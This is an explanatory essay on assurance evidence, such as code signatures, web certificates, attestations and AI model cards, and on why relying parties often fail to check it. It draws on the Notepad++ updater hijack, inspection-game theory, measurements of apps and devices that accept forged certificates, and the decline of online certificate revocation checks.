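# Assurance evidence that nobody verifies, and what it means for AI accountability

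## What assurance evidence is and what it means to verify it

Assurance evidence consists of records that one party makes so that another can check a claim. A software company signs its installers so that customers can tell them from forgeries, and an AI developer publishes test results so that buyers and regulators can judge its model. These records, called assurance artifacts, include signatures, certificates, attestations, audit reports, model cards and logs. An artifact makes a check possible, but someone still has to carry it out.

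The text editor Notepad++ had signed installers, but for a long time its updater, the program that fetches new versions, did not require a valid signature. Paganini (2025), in *Notepad++ fixed updater bugs that allowed malicious update hijacking*, explains that the updater fetched a short file from the project's website, read a download link in it, and then downloaded and ran whatever the link led to. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15556* (2026), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions before 8.8.9 did not cryptographically verify the file with the link or the installer.

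From about June 2025, attackers who had broken into the Notepad++ project's web host sent selected users a link to their own server. The security company Kaspersky reports in *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) that the genuine updater launched the attackers' file. Kaspersky saw attempts on about a dozen machines between July and October, including some at a government organisation in the Philippines, and its products blocked the ones it identified. According to the developer's statement, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), the hosting company found no sign that the attackers had targeted any other customer on the server, and suggested that they knew how weakly the updater checked its downloads.

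The signatures also had a weakness. Privacy Guides' *Notepad++ Subject to Supply Chain Attack for Months* (2026) quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who pointed out that some earlier versions relied on a root certificate that the project had signed itself. Version 8.8.7 moved to a commercial certificate authority. The updater began to verify the installer's signature and certificate, and to abort the update if verification failed, only with version 8.8.9 in December (Notepad++, 2025). The project also began signing the file that contained the link, but as of February 2026 it planned to make the updater enforce that second check only from version 8.9.2.

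### Producer, verifier and relying party

Using assurance evidence involves three roles. The producer makes the artifact or has it made. The relying party acts on the claim that the artifact supports. The verifier checks the artifact, either for itself or for the relying party. In the Notepad++ case, the project was the producer, the updater on each user's computer was the relying party, and there was no verifier.

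The terms "verifier" and "relying party" follow *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. *RATS Architecture* deals with devices that must show they are running the right software. The device, called the attester, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which are known good values that typically come from the manufacturer, and issues a result. The relying party then applies its own policy to the result to decide, for example, whether to let the device onto a network. One entity can hold several roles. For example, the Notepad++ updater has been both verifier and relying party since version 8.8.9.

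Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for evidence to reach a verifier. In the passport model, the attester takes its evidence to a verifier, receives a result, and shows that result to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier that it trusts. An audit that a company commissions and then shows to customers resembles the passport model, while a regulator that gives a company's files to its own expert is using the background-check model. In both models, the relying party still has to check the result against its own requirements; otherwise the verifier's work is wasted.

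### Checking a digital signature

The signer runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short number of fixed length, called the digest. The signer then combines the digest with a private key, which stays secret, to produce the signature. A verifier recomputes the digest from the file and uses the signer's public key to test whether the signature matches the digest.

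RSA is one of three signature methods that NIST, the US standards institute, approves in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). The public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key adds a secret number *d*. Without the padding that real systems add, the signature on a digest *h* is *s* = *h^d* mod *n*, the remainder when *h^d* is divided by *n*. The verifier computes *s^e* mod *n* and checks that the result is *h*. With the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a digest of 4 gives the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the verifier finds 16³ mod 33 = 4. If someone alters the file so that its digest becomes 5, the verifier still gets 4 from the signature and rejects the file because the two numbers differ. In real keys, *n* is hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out *d* from the public key.

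The arithmetic shows that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact file, but not who that holder is. NIST therefore distinguishes verifying a signature, which means checking the mathematics, from validating it, which also requires assurance that the key pair belongs to the claimed signer, that the signer holds the private key, and that the public key is mathematically sound. Without assurance of who owns the key pair, NIST notes, anyone with a working pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. In *Signatures are like backups*, Gaynor argues that choosing the key is the hardest problem in signing software packages, and says designers often give it less thought than the act of signing. He also says that an unverified signature, like a backup that nobody ever restores, provides "zero" guarantees.

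Verification has a wider sense in what follows. It means carrying out a check that could fail, and recording the result.

### Checking a web certificate

A certificate ties a public key to the name of its holder, and a certification authority signs it. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends its certificate, usually with the certificate of the intermediate authority that issued it. The browser already has a list of root authorities, its trust anchors, which came with the browser or the operating system.

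Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, sets out how software should work down this chain from the root. At each certificate it must establish four things:

1. The signature on the certificate verifies under the public key of the authority above.
2. The current time falls within the certificate's validity period.
3. The authority has not revoked the certificate.
4. The issuer named in the certificate is the authority above.

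The software then uses the public key in that certificate to test the next one down, and repeats this until it reaches the bank's own certificate.

As well as checking the chain, a program must check the name on the certificate, because anyone can obtain a genuine certificate for a domain they own. A program that checked only the chain would accept a fraudster's valid certificate for the fraudster's own site in place of the bank's. *Service Identity in TLS* (Saint-Andre and Salz, 2023) describes the name check as a match between the "reference identity", which the client expects, typically based on the address the user typed, and the "presented identity" in the server's certificate.

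A browser can check a certificate's signatures, dates and names using a clock, its list of trusted roots and what the server sent. To find out whether an authority has revoked the certificate, perhaps because someone stole the private key, the browser needs recent information from the authority, which it may not receive.

### Other kinds of artifact

An attestation is a signed statement about a device, a program or how something was made. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for an attestation from a secure processor: the signature must lead back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement (a hash of the loaded software) must match a reference value, and a one-time number must be fresh, so that nobody can replay an old report. Provenance attestations record where a file came from and how it was built.

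A transparency log is a public, append-only record that anyone can search for entries that should not exist. A website's owner can search one for certificates that an authority wrongly issued in the site's name. The log does not stop the authority from issuing them, so its benefit depends on someone checking it.

An audit report states what the auditor examined, which standard they applied, and what they found. A reader can check whether its scope covers the product in question and whether it lists exceptions. A more thorough check repeats part of the auditor's work.

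A model card is a developer's written description of an AI model's purpose, tests and limits. For a large system, it is often called a system card. A signature could show that the developer wrote the card, but someone has to repeat the tests or inspect the underlying results to find out whether the reported scores are right.

An audit log is a record of what a system did, kept for later review. In *AIREP*, a proposed protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems as they run, Abak (2026) warns that a record of a monitor's decision to block an action does not establish that the instruction arrived, that the system stopped, or that stopping it had the intended effect.

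### Five stages from production to action

After a piece of evidence is produced, it must pass through five stages before it has any effect on the world, and it can get stuck at each. Suppose a rule requires an audit report for each of 1,000 AI systems, 200 of which have a serious fault. The counts below are invented.

| Stage | What has happened | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | The producer has made the artifact, or had it made | 960 |
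| Available | The relying party or its verifier can obtain it | 800 |
| Opened | A person or program has loaded or read it | 120 |
| Checked | Someone has carried out a check that could fail, and recorded the result | 30 |
| Acted on | The result has changed what the relying party did | 2 |

The authority in charge could truthfully announce 96% compliance even though verifiers checked reports for only 3% of the systems. If faults are spread evenly, verifiers will find six faulty systems in those 30 checks. In this example two of the six get repaired, leaving the other 198 faulty systems running as before.

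The table also shows that getting more reports opened could increase the number of checks more than improving compliance could. If every producer complied and the later proportions stayed the same, the number of checks would rise from 30 to about 31. Doubling the share of available reports that somebody opens would raise it to 60.

Software can complete the last three stages in an instant, as a browser does when it loads a certificate, tests it and shows the page or a warning. Software can also load a signature file without ever testing it, so opening and checking need separate counts. How often relying parties check evidence in practice has to be measured, and it varies a great deal with the kind of evidence.

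### Integrity is not truth

Even a careful check of a signature shows only whether the record is intact and which key signed it. A producer with a valid key can sign a false report, as Abak points out, and can omit inconvenient information. Bicakci describes the same limit for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. Attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rubric processed the original proposal, but not that the score was fair.

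A true record can mislead too. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a maker of JavaScript libraries, all with cryptographically valid provenance attestations. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a graded standard for secure software builds, a code change proposed by an outsider ran inside TanStack's trusted build system and planted malicious code in a store of cached files. The official release process later loaded that store, and the planted code read a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages. The attestations correctly named the repository, the build service and the release process, so a customer who compared them with the expected values would have found no mismatch.

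Several reports said the attestations met SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project corrected them, explaining that npm, the registry that distributed the packages, reaches Level 2 with its built-in provenance. Level 2 does not require the build platform to stop one build from tampering with another. A platform that met Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache.

Both release runs published packages despite ending in failure, a warning sign that the attestations did not contain. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard provenance-checking tools do not check whether a run failed. An independent party could also rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines and compare the result with the published package. Checking whether a signed statement is true generally requires information from outside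 the statement, which both methods provide.

### Failing open and failing closed

A relying party also needs a rule for what to do when a check does not succeed. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways the process can fail in the passport model. The evidence may fail the verifier's policy, the verifier's result may fall short of what the relying party requires, or the verifier may be unreachable and so give no result.

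A fail-closed system stops in all three cases, while a fail-open system carries on. Many designs mix the two, refusing a bad signature but proceeding when a revocation server does not respond. This is convenient, but an attacker who has a stolen key and can intercept a victim's traffic may also be able to block the query that would have exposed the key as stolen. Failing closed can also interrupt legitimate work. If a hospital's system releases patient records only to computers with a fresh attestation, an hour's outage at the verifier means an hour without records, and the staff will press for an exception.

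Abak's protocol gives a test that could not be run a different label from a test that failed, and never counts it as a pass. Organisations also have to decide how to treat missing documents. A purchasing department that signs a contract before the supplier's promised audit report arrives has failed open, because it has treated missing evidence as a pass.

### What a planted-fault test can show

When all the evidence is valid, a relying party that checks it and one that does not will both accept everything. Counting published artifacts cannot distinguish them either, because the count only describes what producers do. The two behave differently only when they receive invalid evidence. In a planted-fault test, a tester deliberately gives a relying party invalid evidence to see whether it is rejected.

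For a web certificate, the tester would prepare five certificates, each with only one fault: a damaged signature, an unknown root, the wrong name, a past expiry date, or revocation by the issuer. Isolating the faults means that a wrongful acceptance shows which check is missing. The set should also include a valid certificate, because otherwise a program that rejects everything would pass. For Notepad++, a single unsigned installer would have been enough, because an updater from before version 8.8.9 would have run it, regardless of how many properly signed releases the project had published.

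The strength of the evidence from planted faults depends on the number of trials. If a checker refuses all of 60 independent planted faults of one kind, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it lets through fewer than about 5% of such faults. Ten refusals out of ten only rule out rates above roughly 26%. People who know that a test is under way may also check more carefully than usual. The result covers only the kinds of fault the tester planted, so a checker that refused every forged, expired and misnamed attestation would still have accepted the ones on the TanStack packages.

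## Why parties that rely on evidence may not check it

Every check takes time or money, and most find nothing wrong because most artifacts are genuine. A relying party is therefore tempted to skip checks, and a producer who knows this is tempted to cheat. Game theorists study this conflict as the inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces it to arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

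### The inspection game

The simplest version has one producer and one relying party. The producer chooses whether to cheat, and the relying party chooses whether to check the artifact, without either seeing the other's choice. A producer who cheats gains *g* if the artifact goes unchecked and incurs a penalty *F* if it is checked. A check costs the relying party *c*, always exposes cheating, and averts a loss *L*, which is larger than *c*.

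| | Producer is honest | Producer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Relying party checks | Relying party −*c*, producer 0 | Relying party −*c*, producer −*F* |
| Relying party does not check | Both 0 | Relying party −*L*, producer +*g* |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the producer is always honest, the relying party saves money by not checking, but then the producer gains by cheating. Once the producer cheats, the relying party gains by checking again. Constant checking makes the producer honest, and the cycle repeats. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, the producer chooses at random whether to cheat and the relying party chooses at random whether to check.

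Suppose the relying party checks with probability *p*. Cheating then earns the producer (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* on average and honesty earns nothing, so the two are equal when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *F*). If the relying party checked more often than that, the producer would stop cheating and the checks would be a waste. Now suppose the producer cheats with probability *q*. Checking costs the relying party *c* and not checking costs it *qL* on average, so it has no preference when *q* = *c*/*L*.

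With *g* = 10, *F* = 90, *c* = 1 and *L* = 100, the relying party checks 10% of artifacts and the producer cheats on 1%. The relying party misses 90% of the bad artifacts, or 0.9% of all artifacts. Including the costs of checking, it loses an average of 1 per artifact, the same as if it checked everything.

Researchers who work on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain together, call this the verifier's dilemma. On some of these networks, computers compete to add the next block of transactions, and one that stops to verify the last block falls behind, as *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which is about how to show that someone did the AI training they claim to have done, proves that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", no system of rewards and fines has an equilibrium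 in which producers never cheat and verifiers always check. That paper and *It Takes Two* (2024) both explain that as cheating becomes rarer, a verifier collects the reward for catching it too seldom to cover the cost of checking.

One way around the theorem is to require more than a verdict from verifiers. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) describes a scheme in which verifiers must sometimes publish their results, and they can find out whether it is their turn only by doing the whole computation. The scheme pays them for checking even when nobody has cheated. A reviewer's signature under the word "approved" doesn't show that a review took place, because signing takes the same effort with or without one.

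### Larger penalties and cheaper checks

The penalty *F* appears only in the formula for checking, so a larger penalty makes the relying party check less and leaves cheating as common as before. If *F* rises from 90 to 190 in the example, checks fall from 10% to 5% of artifacts, cheating stays at 1%, and slightly more bad artifacts get through. Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about crime and policing. Lowering the cost of a check reduces cheating without changing how often the relying party checks. If *c* falls from 1 to 0.1, cheating falls from 1% to 0.1%.

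The result depends on who receives the fine. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, a cheater's deposit goes to whoever exposes the false claim, so a larger deposit reduces cheating as well as checking. If the relying party in the example collected the fine of 90, the cheating rate would be 1/(90 + 100), or about 0.5%.

Real behaviour only partly fits the theory. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies it to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. The theory predicts that the rate of checks will equal the fare divided by the fine, and the city's figures roughly matched. It also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

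*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the penalty result in a laboratory with 196 people. Some could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. In theory, raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reported a later experiment with 200 people, in which stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspection, which the theory does not predict. For someone designing rules about evidence, making checks cheaper or more rewarding looks like the safer choice, because it reduces cheating both in theory and in the laboratory, while larger penalties do so only in the laboratory.

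*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates people who copy others who are doing better, and in this simulation penalties regain some of their effect. Penalties eliminated cheating when they were either high or barely above the gain from cheating, and worked worst in between. But when there were very few inspectors compared with the people they inspected, the size of the penalty no longer mattered. If cheating started out rare, inspectors who kept checking did worse than colleagues who had stopped, so they stopped too, and everyone ended up cheating. Real institutions can restart inspection after the last inspector stops, but the model does not allow this, so the result is best read as a warning about how checking may lapse while cheating is still rare.

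### Committing to checks in advance

So far neither side has been able to commit to a policy in advance. Avenhaus also describes an "inspector leadership" game, in which the inspector first announces a checking policy that the other side believes. If the relying party in the example commits to checking 10% of artifacts, or slightly more, the producer gains nothing by cheating and stays honest. The relying party's average cost drops from 1 per artifact to 0.1. Larger penalties also become useful, because with *F* = 190 a commitment to check 5% is enough.

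von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends this to an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. The other side, who can count the visits, obeys the rules as long as some inspections remain. A regulator that can afford five audits a year should therefore avoid finishing the fifth in June.

If producers are honest, checks of their evidence will find nothing year after year, and someone will propose cutting the checks. A commitment to keep checking has to withstand that pressure. Laws, contracts and software can make the checks harder to cut. For example, the Notepad++ updater now checks the signature on every installer, no matter how many earlier signatures were valid.

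Commitment can also help a producer that cheats. *opML* (2024), which describes a way of checking machine-learning results on a blockchain, points out that if a producer cheats just below the equilibrium rate, a rational verifier never checks. In the example, a producer that cheated in 0.9% of cases would never be caught.

Mamageishvili and Felten note that a system's designer could remedy this by planting false claims often enough to make constant checking worthwhile. Since a planted fault does no harm if it gets through, the checker needs a reward for finding it or a fine for missing it. If the reward is 100 and each check costs 1, planting faults in slightly more than 1% of artifacts would make it worthwhile to check every one. Random re-checks of auditors' work, such as those in a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, put similar pressure on the auditors.

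### Many relying parties

Many artifacts have thousands of users. Suppose that 10,000 people download the same file and each independently has a 0.05% chance of checking its signature. Docker, which hosts packaged software, has said that its own signature-checking feature is used at a lower rate than that. The chance that at least one person checks is 1 − 0.9995^10,000, or about 99.3%. If an attacker sends a doctored file to only one person, the chance that anyone checks it is 0.05%.

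If each of the dozen or so targets that Kaspersky identified in the Notepad++ attack had a 0.05% chance of checking, the chance that at least one of them would check was about 0.6%. Having many users also helps less when they do not decide separately. If the 10,000 users worked for ten organisations, each with one policy for all its staff, there would be only ten decisions, and the chance that at least one organisation would check would be about 0.5%.

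People may also check less because they expect somebody else to do it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this as a game and links it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané had observed among bystanders. Each of *n* parties gains *b* if at least one of them checks, and anyone who checks loses *c*. If each party abstains with probability *x*, the chance that none of the others checks is *x*^(*n*−1). A party is indifferent between checking and abstaining when *b* times this chance equals *c*, so *x*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* abstain is then (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)), which rises with *n*. The following table uses *c* = 1 and *b* = 100.

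| Number of parties | Chance that a given party checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.60% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 0.95% |
| 10,000 | 0.046% | 1.0% |

Adding parties raises the chance that nobody checks, but never above *c*/*b*. With 10,000 parties, hardly anyone checks, yet there is a 99% chance that someone does. Much depends on *b*, which is an average over good and bad artifacts. If checking a bad artifact averts a loss of 100 but only one artifact in 1,000 is bad, *b* is 0.1, which is less than the cost of the check, so nobody has a reason to check.

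Mamageishvili and Felten combine the two games by letting the producer respond to the number of checkers. Adding checkers then doesn't change the chance that at least one of them checks, because each checks less often. Cheating becomes more common, since checkers who split the reward profit from checking only if there is more cheating to catch. In their numerical example, going from one checker to twelve raises the chance of a false claim from about 0.9 to 3.4 in a million. They recommend as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case one goes offline.

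In experiments, groups do better than the theory of the volunteer's dilemma predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as expected, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave some players a much lower cost of volunteering than their partners. In equilibrium, the low-cost players would abstain half the time and their partners would almost always volunteer. Instead, only 5% of the low-cost players abstained, while 81% of their partners did. When two players had equal costs, 39% abstained. At these rates, random pairing would leave 15% of the equal pairs without a volunteer, but only 4% of the unequal ones. Part of that difference reflects the lower cost, but the players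 also seem to have agreed, without speaking, on who should volunteer. An institution can establish the same understanding by naming a checker.

### When a few checkers are enough

It would be wasteful for 10,000 people to repeat the same check, and a low rate of checking may do no harm if one competent person can protect the rest. This is a serious objection to treating every unchecked signature as a failure. Optimistic rollups, the systems that Mamageishvili and Felten study, rely on this kind of protection. A rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain and posts only the results there. Others then have a long waiting period to challenge a result, and one honest checker is enough to defeat a false one.

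That works because every checker sees the same claim, challenges are public, and the software rejects any claim that loses a challenge. Much assurance evidence lacks at least one of these features.

In the Notepad++ case, a careful user who examined the official installer would have found it genuine and could not have known that other people were receiving something else. A transparency log can help if users' software refuses any file that is not in the public record. An outside expert who repeats the tests in an AI model's system card helps other customers only if they get the same model with the same settings.

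A warning also helps others only if it reaches them in time. A buyer that finds a flaw in an audit report can walk away from the deal, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from warning the next buyer. Silence is also hard to interpret. Mamageishvili and Felten note that when a checker in a rollup posts nothing, it may have found the claim to be true or may never have looked. Similarly, a model card that has drawn no complaints may be accurate, or nobody may have checked it.

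Finally, someone with the power to stop the harm has to act. A rollup does this automatically, but a researcher who finds a false statement in a company's safety report can usually only publish the finding and hope that a customer or regulator responds.

### When skipping the check is rational

Checking evidence may take more effort than it saves, even when nobody else will check it. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made this argument about security advice to ordinary computer users. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims can benefit. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, following advice against it has to take less than one second a day to be worthwhile.

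Herley estimated that phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords, caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average was 2.2 minutes per user per year. Studying web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long as the time it would save even if it prevented every attack. The direct losses came to about 33 cents per American internet user, and banks generally refunded them. Herley also found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all the warnings came from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates.

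Herley did not conclude that certificates were useless, and the inspection game suggests why. Phishing sites at the time mostly avoided certificates, and Herley's explanation is that attackers preferred having none to risking a warning. The check was changing what attackers did, and a count of rescued users doesn't include that effect. The attack rate with checks in place is therefore little evidence of what the rate would be without them.

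The argument also depends on checks requiring people's attention every day across a whole population. Software can verify a signature in a fraction of a second without anyone's attention. But it still produces false alarms, which someone has to investigate. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, false alarms are enough to bring back the inspector's dilemma even when inspections are free. If a program rejects valid files every week, people will probably turn off its checks.

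An institution can spread the effort of one check over everyone it serves. Suppose a public agency spends 40 hours examining the audit report for a system that will handle 100,000 people's claims. That is about 1.4 seconds of work per person. If the work has a 1% chance of sparing each person an hour of trouble, it saves an average of 36 seconds per person.

But the agency may not count those seconds, because they are other people's time. Herley's users could ignore advice partly because their banks bore the losses. Similarly, when a company buys a faulty hiring model, most of the harm falls on the applicants it wrongly rejects. If the total loss is 100 and the company bears only 0.5 of it, a check that costs 1 is never worthwhile for the company, and in the inspection game the producer then cheats every time. If the company were liable for 50, the cheating rate would fall to 2%.

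## Tests with forged, expired and revoked certificates

Software can check a certificate in milliseconds, so saving time is rarely a good reason to skip the check. To find out whether a program checks, a tester places a computer between the program and its server, and answers in the server's place with a certificate that the program should reject. A program that checks properly ends the connection. If the program sends its data anyway, the tester can read it, and so could an attacker in the same position, such as someone running a fake wifi hotspot.

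The tester can use a forged certificate, which has the right name but comes from an invented authority, or a genuine one for the tester's own domain, which has the wrong name. Testing only with an expired certificate can mislead, because some programs check only the dates. They would reject the expired certificate but accept a forged certificate with current dates.

In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested software other than browsers in this way, using forged certificates and a genuine one for their own domain. The programs that failed included payment software from Amazon and PayPal, several online shopping carts, and the Android app of the American bank Chase. Many used standard libraries that could have done the check, but the programs' developers had misunderstood the settings. In the cURL library, for example, setting one option to 2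 made the library compare the name on the certificate with the server's name, while setting it to 1 only made it check that the certificate contained a name. Some developers set the option to "true", which the programming language PHP converted to 1.

### Household devices

More than a decade later, Jin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, recorded the traffic of 77 popular devices sold in China, including cameras, smart plugs and speakers. When they switched the devices back on, 40 made certificate-based connections to a total of 106 servers. The researchers replaced the servers' certificates with ones from mitmproxy, a common interception tool. For 38 of the 106 servers, just over a third, the device carried on as normal.

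These failures involved 23 of the 40 devices. The share of devices is higher than the share of servers because a device fails if it accepts even one forgery. In the decrypted traffic, the researchers could read device logs and a field that may hold a device's secret key, which could help an attacker control the device remotely. A device that refused the replacement certificate might still accept a genuine certificate with the wrong name, but detecting that requires a separate test.

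Jin and colleagues compare their result with a 2021 study by Paracha and colleagues, in which 11 of 32 devices (34%) accepted a replaced certificate. The Chinese rate is higher, at 58%. But Jin and colleagues chose their devices by brand recognition and customer reviews, not at random, so a different choice of brands could have changed the rate considerably.

### Android apps

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Okara*, tested a much larger sample of 37,349 Android apps, about half from Google Play and half from AppChina, a Chinese app store. They picked apps with many downloads and used the latest version as of March 2025. A program opened each app and tapped its screens at random to make the app connect to as many servers as possible. A test computer intercepted the connections.

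In total, 8,374 apps (22%) accepted either a forged certificate or a genuine one for the wrong domain. The failure rate was 39.4% for apps from AppChina and 3.2% for those from Google Play, so the combined figure is a poor guide to Android apps in general. It would have been about 7% if nine in ten of the apps had come from Google Play.

The scan probably missed some faulty apps, because it detects one only if the random tapping happens to trigger a vulnerable connection. In trials on 100 apps that the researchers had also tested by hand, the tapping found 58% to 74% of the vulnerable ones, depending on the number of taps.

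Yang and colleagues also installed their own root certificate on the test phones, which made their forged certificates look genuine to Android. About 75% of the apps accepted them. An app can protect itself by "pinning", which means accepting only certificates or authorities that its developer chose in advance. The researchers left this test out of their main count because an attacker would first have to install a root certificate on the victim's phone. Including it would have more than tripled the failure rate, so the reported rate depends on what the testers expect an app to refuse.

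Most failing apps checked some connections and not others. Across the whole sample, only about 5% of connections were vulnerable, but some of them carried sensitive data. Of 100 popular failing apps that the researchers examined, 39 exposed a connection used for logging in or registering, and 13 exposed one used for payments. With some overlap, 27% of the apps exposed connections that carried program code. An attacker could use such a connection to replace the code, much as the Notepad++ attackers replaced the installer.

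Within the sample, an app's number of downloads had practically no correlation with whether it failed, so having more users who could in principle notice the fault does not seem to have helped. The researchers also tested five years of old versions of 100 faulty apps and found that the median app had been vulnerable for 1,384 days, or almost four years. Because they chose apps already known to be faulty, the sample favours long-lasting faults, and the typical fault is probably shorter-lived.

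### Why apps accept forgeries

The researchers located the responsible code in about half of the failing apps. Android has its own certificate check, but developers can replace it with their own function, which should raise an error when it finds a bad certificate. The most common fault was an empty function, which never raised an error, so Android treated every certificate as good. Other apps had a name check that always returned "true", or told the built-in browser to ignore certificate errors. Some checked only the certificate's dates, and some switched the check off when a debugging option was set.

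About 41% of the faults came from third-party libraries. One part of an app can also disable a check that another part relies on. Yang and colleagues give the example of a function that correctly leaves the name check to the system's default, while code elsewhere in the app has replaced that default with a check that approves everything. Someone who reviewed only the function would find nothing wrong, but a test with a certificate for the wrong name would expose the fault.

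The inspection game does not describe these failures well, because skipping the certificate check saves the developer almost nothing. More likely, someone disabled the check to get a test server working, or copied code that disabled it, and then had no reason to notice, because the app still works normally as long as it connects to genuine servers.

These tests show that an app would accept a forged certificate from anyone able to intercept its traffic, but not whether anyone has tried this. Yang and colleagues attacked only their own devices in a laboratory, and neither they nor Jin and colleagues measured how many users had been harmed.

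### Revoked certificates

A browser that never looks up revocations will accept a revoked certificate, because the certificate's signature, name and dates still pass. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) studied 74 internet-wide scans of web servers, made between October 2013 and March 2015, and found that authorities had revoked 8% of the certificates the servers presented. That share was probably unusually high because of Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in April 2014 that could leak private keys and led many websites to replace their certificates. Revocation also has harmless causes, such as a company closing a website, so the 8% does not measure how many keys were stolen.

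The researchers then set up test websites with revoked certificates and visited them with 30 combinations of browser and operating system. In some tests, the authority had revoked the website's own certificate, and in others an intermediate certificate further up the chain. The researchers also varied how the browser could look up the revocation and whether the lookup server responded properly, returned an error or did not respond. A control site had an unrevoked certificate.

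Many desktop browsers failed to check for revocation in at least some cases, and mobile browsers never checked. The tests needed to include a revocation server that did not respond, because a browser that rejects a revoked certificate when the lookup works may still accept it when the lookup fails.

### Why online checks gave little protection

Authorities originally published certificate revocation lists, which browsers were supposed to download regularly. The lists grew too large for that. In 1999, engineers standardised an alternative, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which let a browser query the authority about one certificate at a time.

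Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, explains how the checks came to fail open. Internet Explorer turned them on by default only in 2006, and Firefox in 2008. Authorities had little OCSP traffic, so they spent little on their servers, which performed badly when more browsers began to use them. Browser makers didn't want an authority's outage to make thousands of websites unreachable, so their browsers ignored failed lookups. Public wifi networks that block the internet until the user logs in also caused problems. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers that used OCSP still continued with the connection after a failed lookup.

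Ignoring failed lookups defeats the purpose of the check, since an attacker who can use a stolen key can usually block the lookup. Even when an answer arrived, it could be out of date. Ristić surveyed several popular authorities and found that their answers stayed valid for about seven days. An attacker could save a favourable answer from before the revocation and keep presenting it until it expired.

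Engineers did design a fail-closed version. A website could fetch the authority's signed answer itself and attach it to the connection, a method called stapling. A marker in the certificate, called Must-Staple, required the browser to refuse the connection if the answer was missing. Firefox supported the marker, but Chrome and Safari did not. Popular web server software also handled stapling so poorly that a website using the marker risked going offline.

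Chrome stopped making routine OCSP checks in 2012. Ristić calls it "a better browser" for that, because a check that an attacker can switch off takes time without protecting anyone from the attack it is meant to stop. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, was still answering about 12 billion OCSP requests a day when it decided to close the service. Usage figures can show that a check is missing, but a high count does not show that the check could stop anything.

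*Ending OCSP Support in 2025* gives a different main reason for Let's Encrypt's decision to close the service: every request revealed to the authority which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep those records, but a government could have forced it to. The service also took up considerable resources. Let's Encrypt stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates in May 2025 and turned off the service on 6 August (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). It now publishes only revocation lists.

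Some software still depended on these lookups. Google's certificate authority postponed ending its own OCSP support until 1 May 2026 because customers had asked for more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

Another response is to make certificates expire sooner, since clients check expiry dates more reliably than revocations. Ristić describes Let's Encrypt's plan to offer certificates that last six days. A thief could use the key of such a certificate for at most six days, slightly less than the seven days a saved OCSP answer might have worked.

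### A complete list on the user's own computer

A browser that already has the full list of revoked certificates can check a certificate without an online query that an attacker could block. The obstacle was the size of the lists. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the roughly 3,000 lists that certificate authorities publish total 300 MB, and the only way to keep them current is to download them repeatedly.

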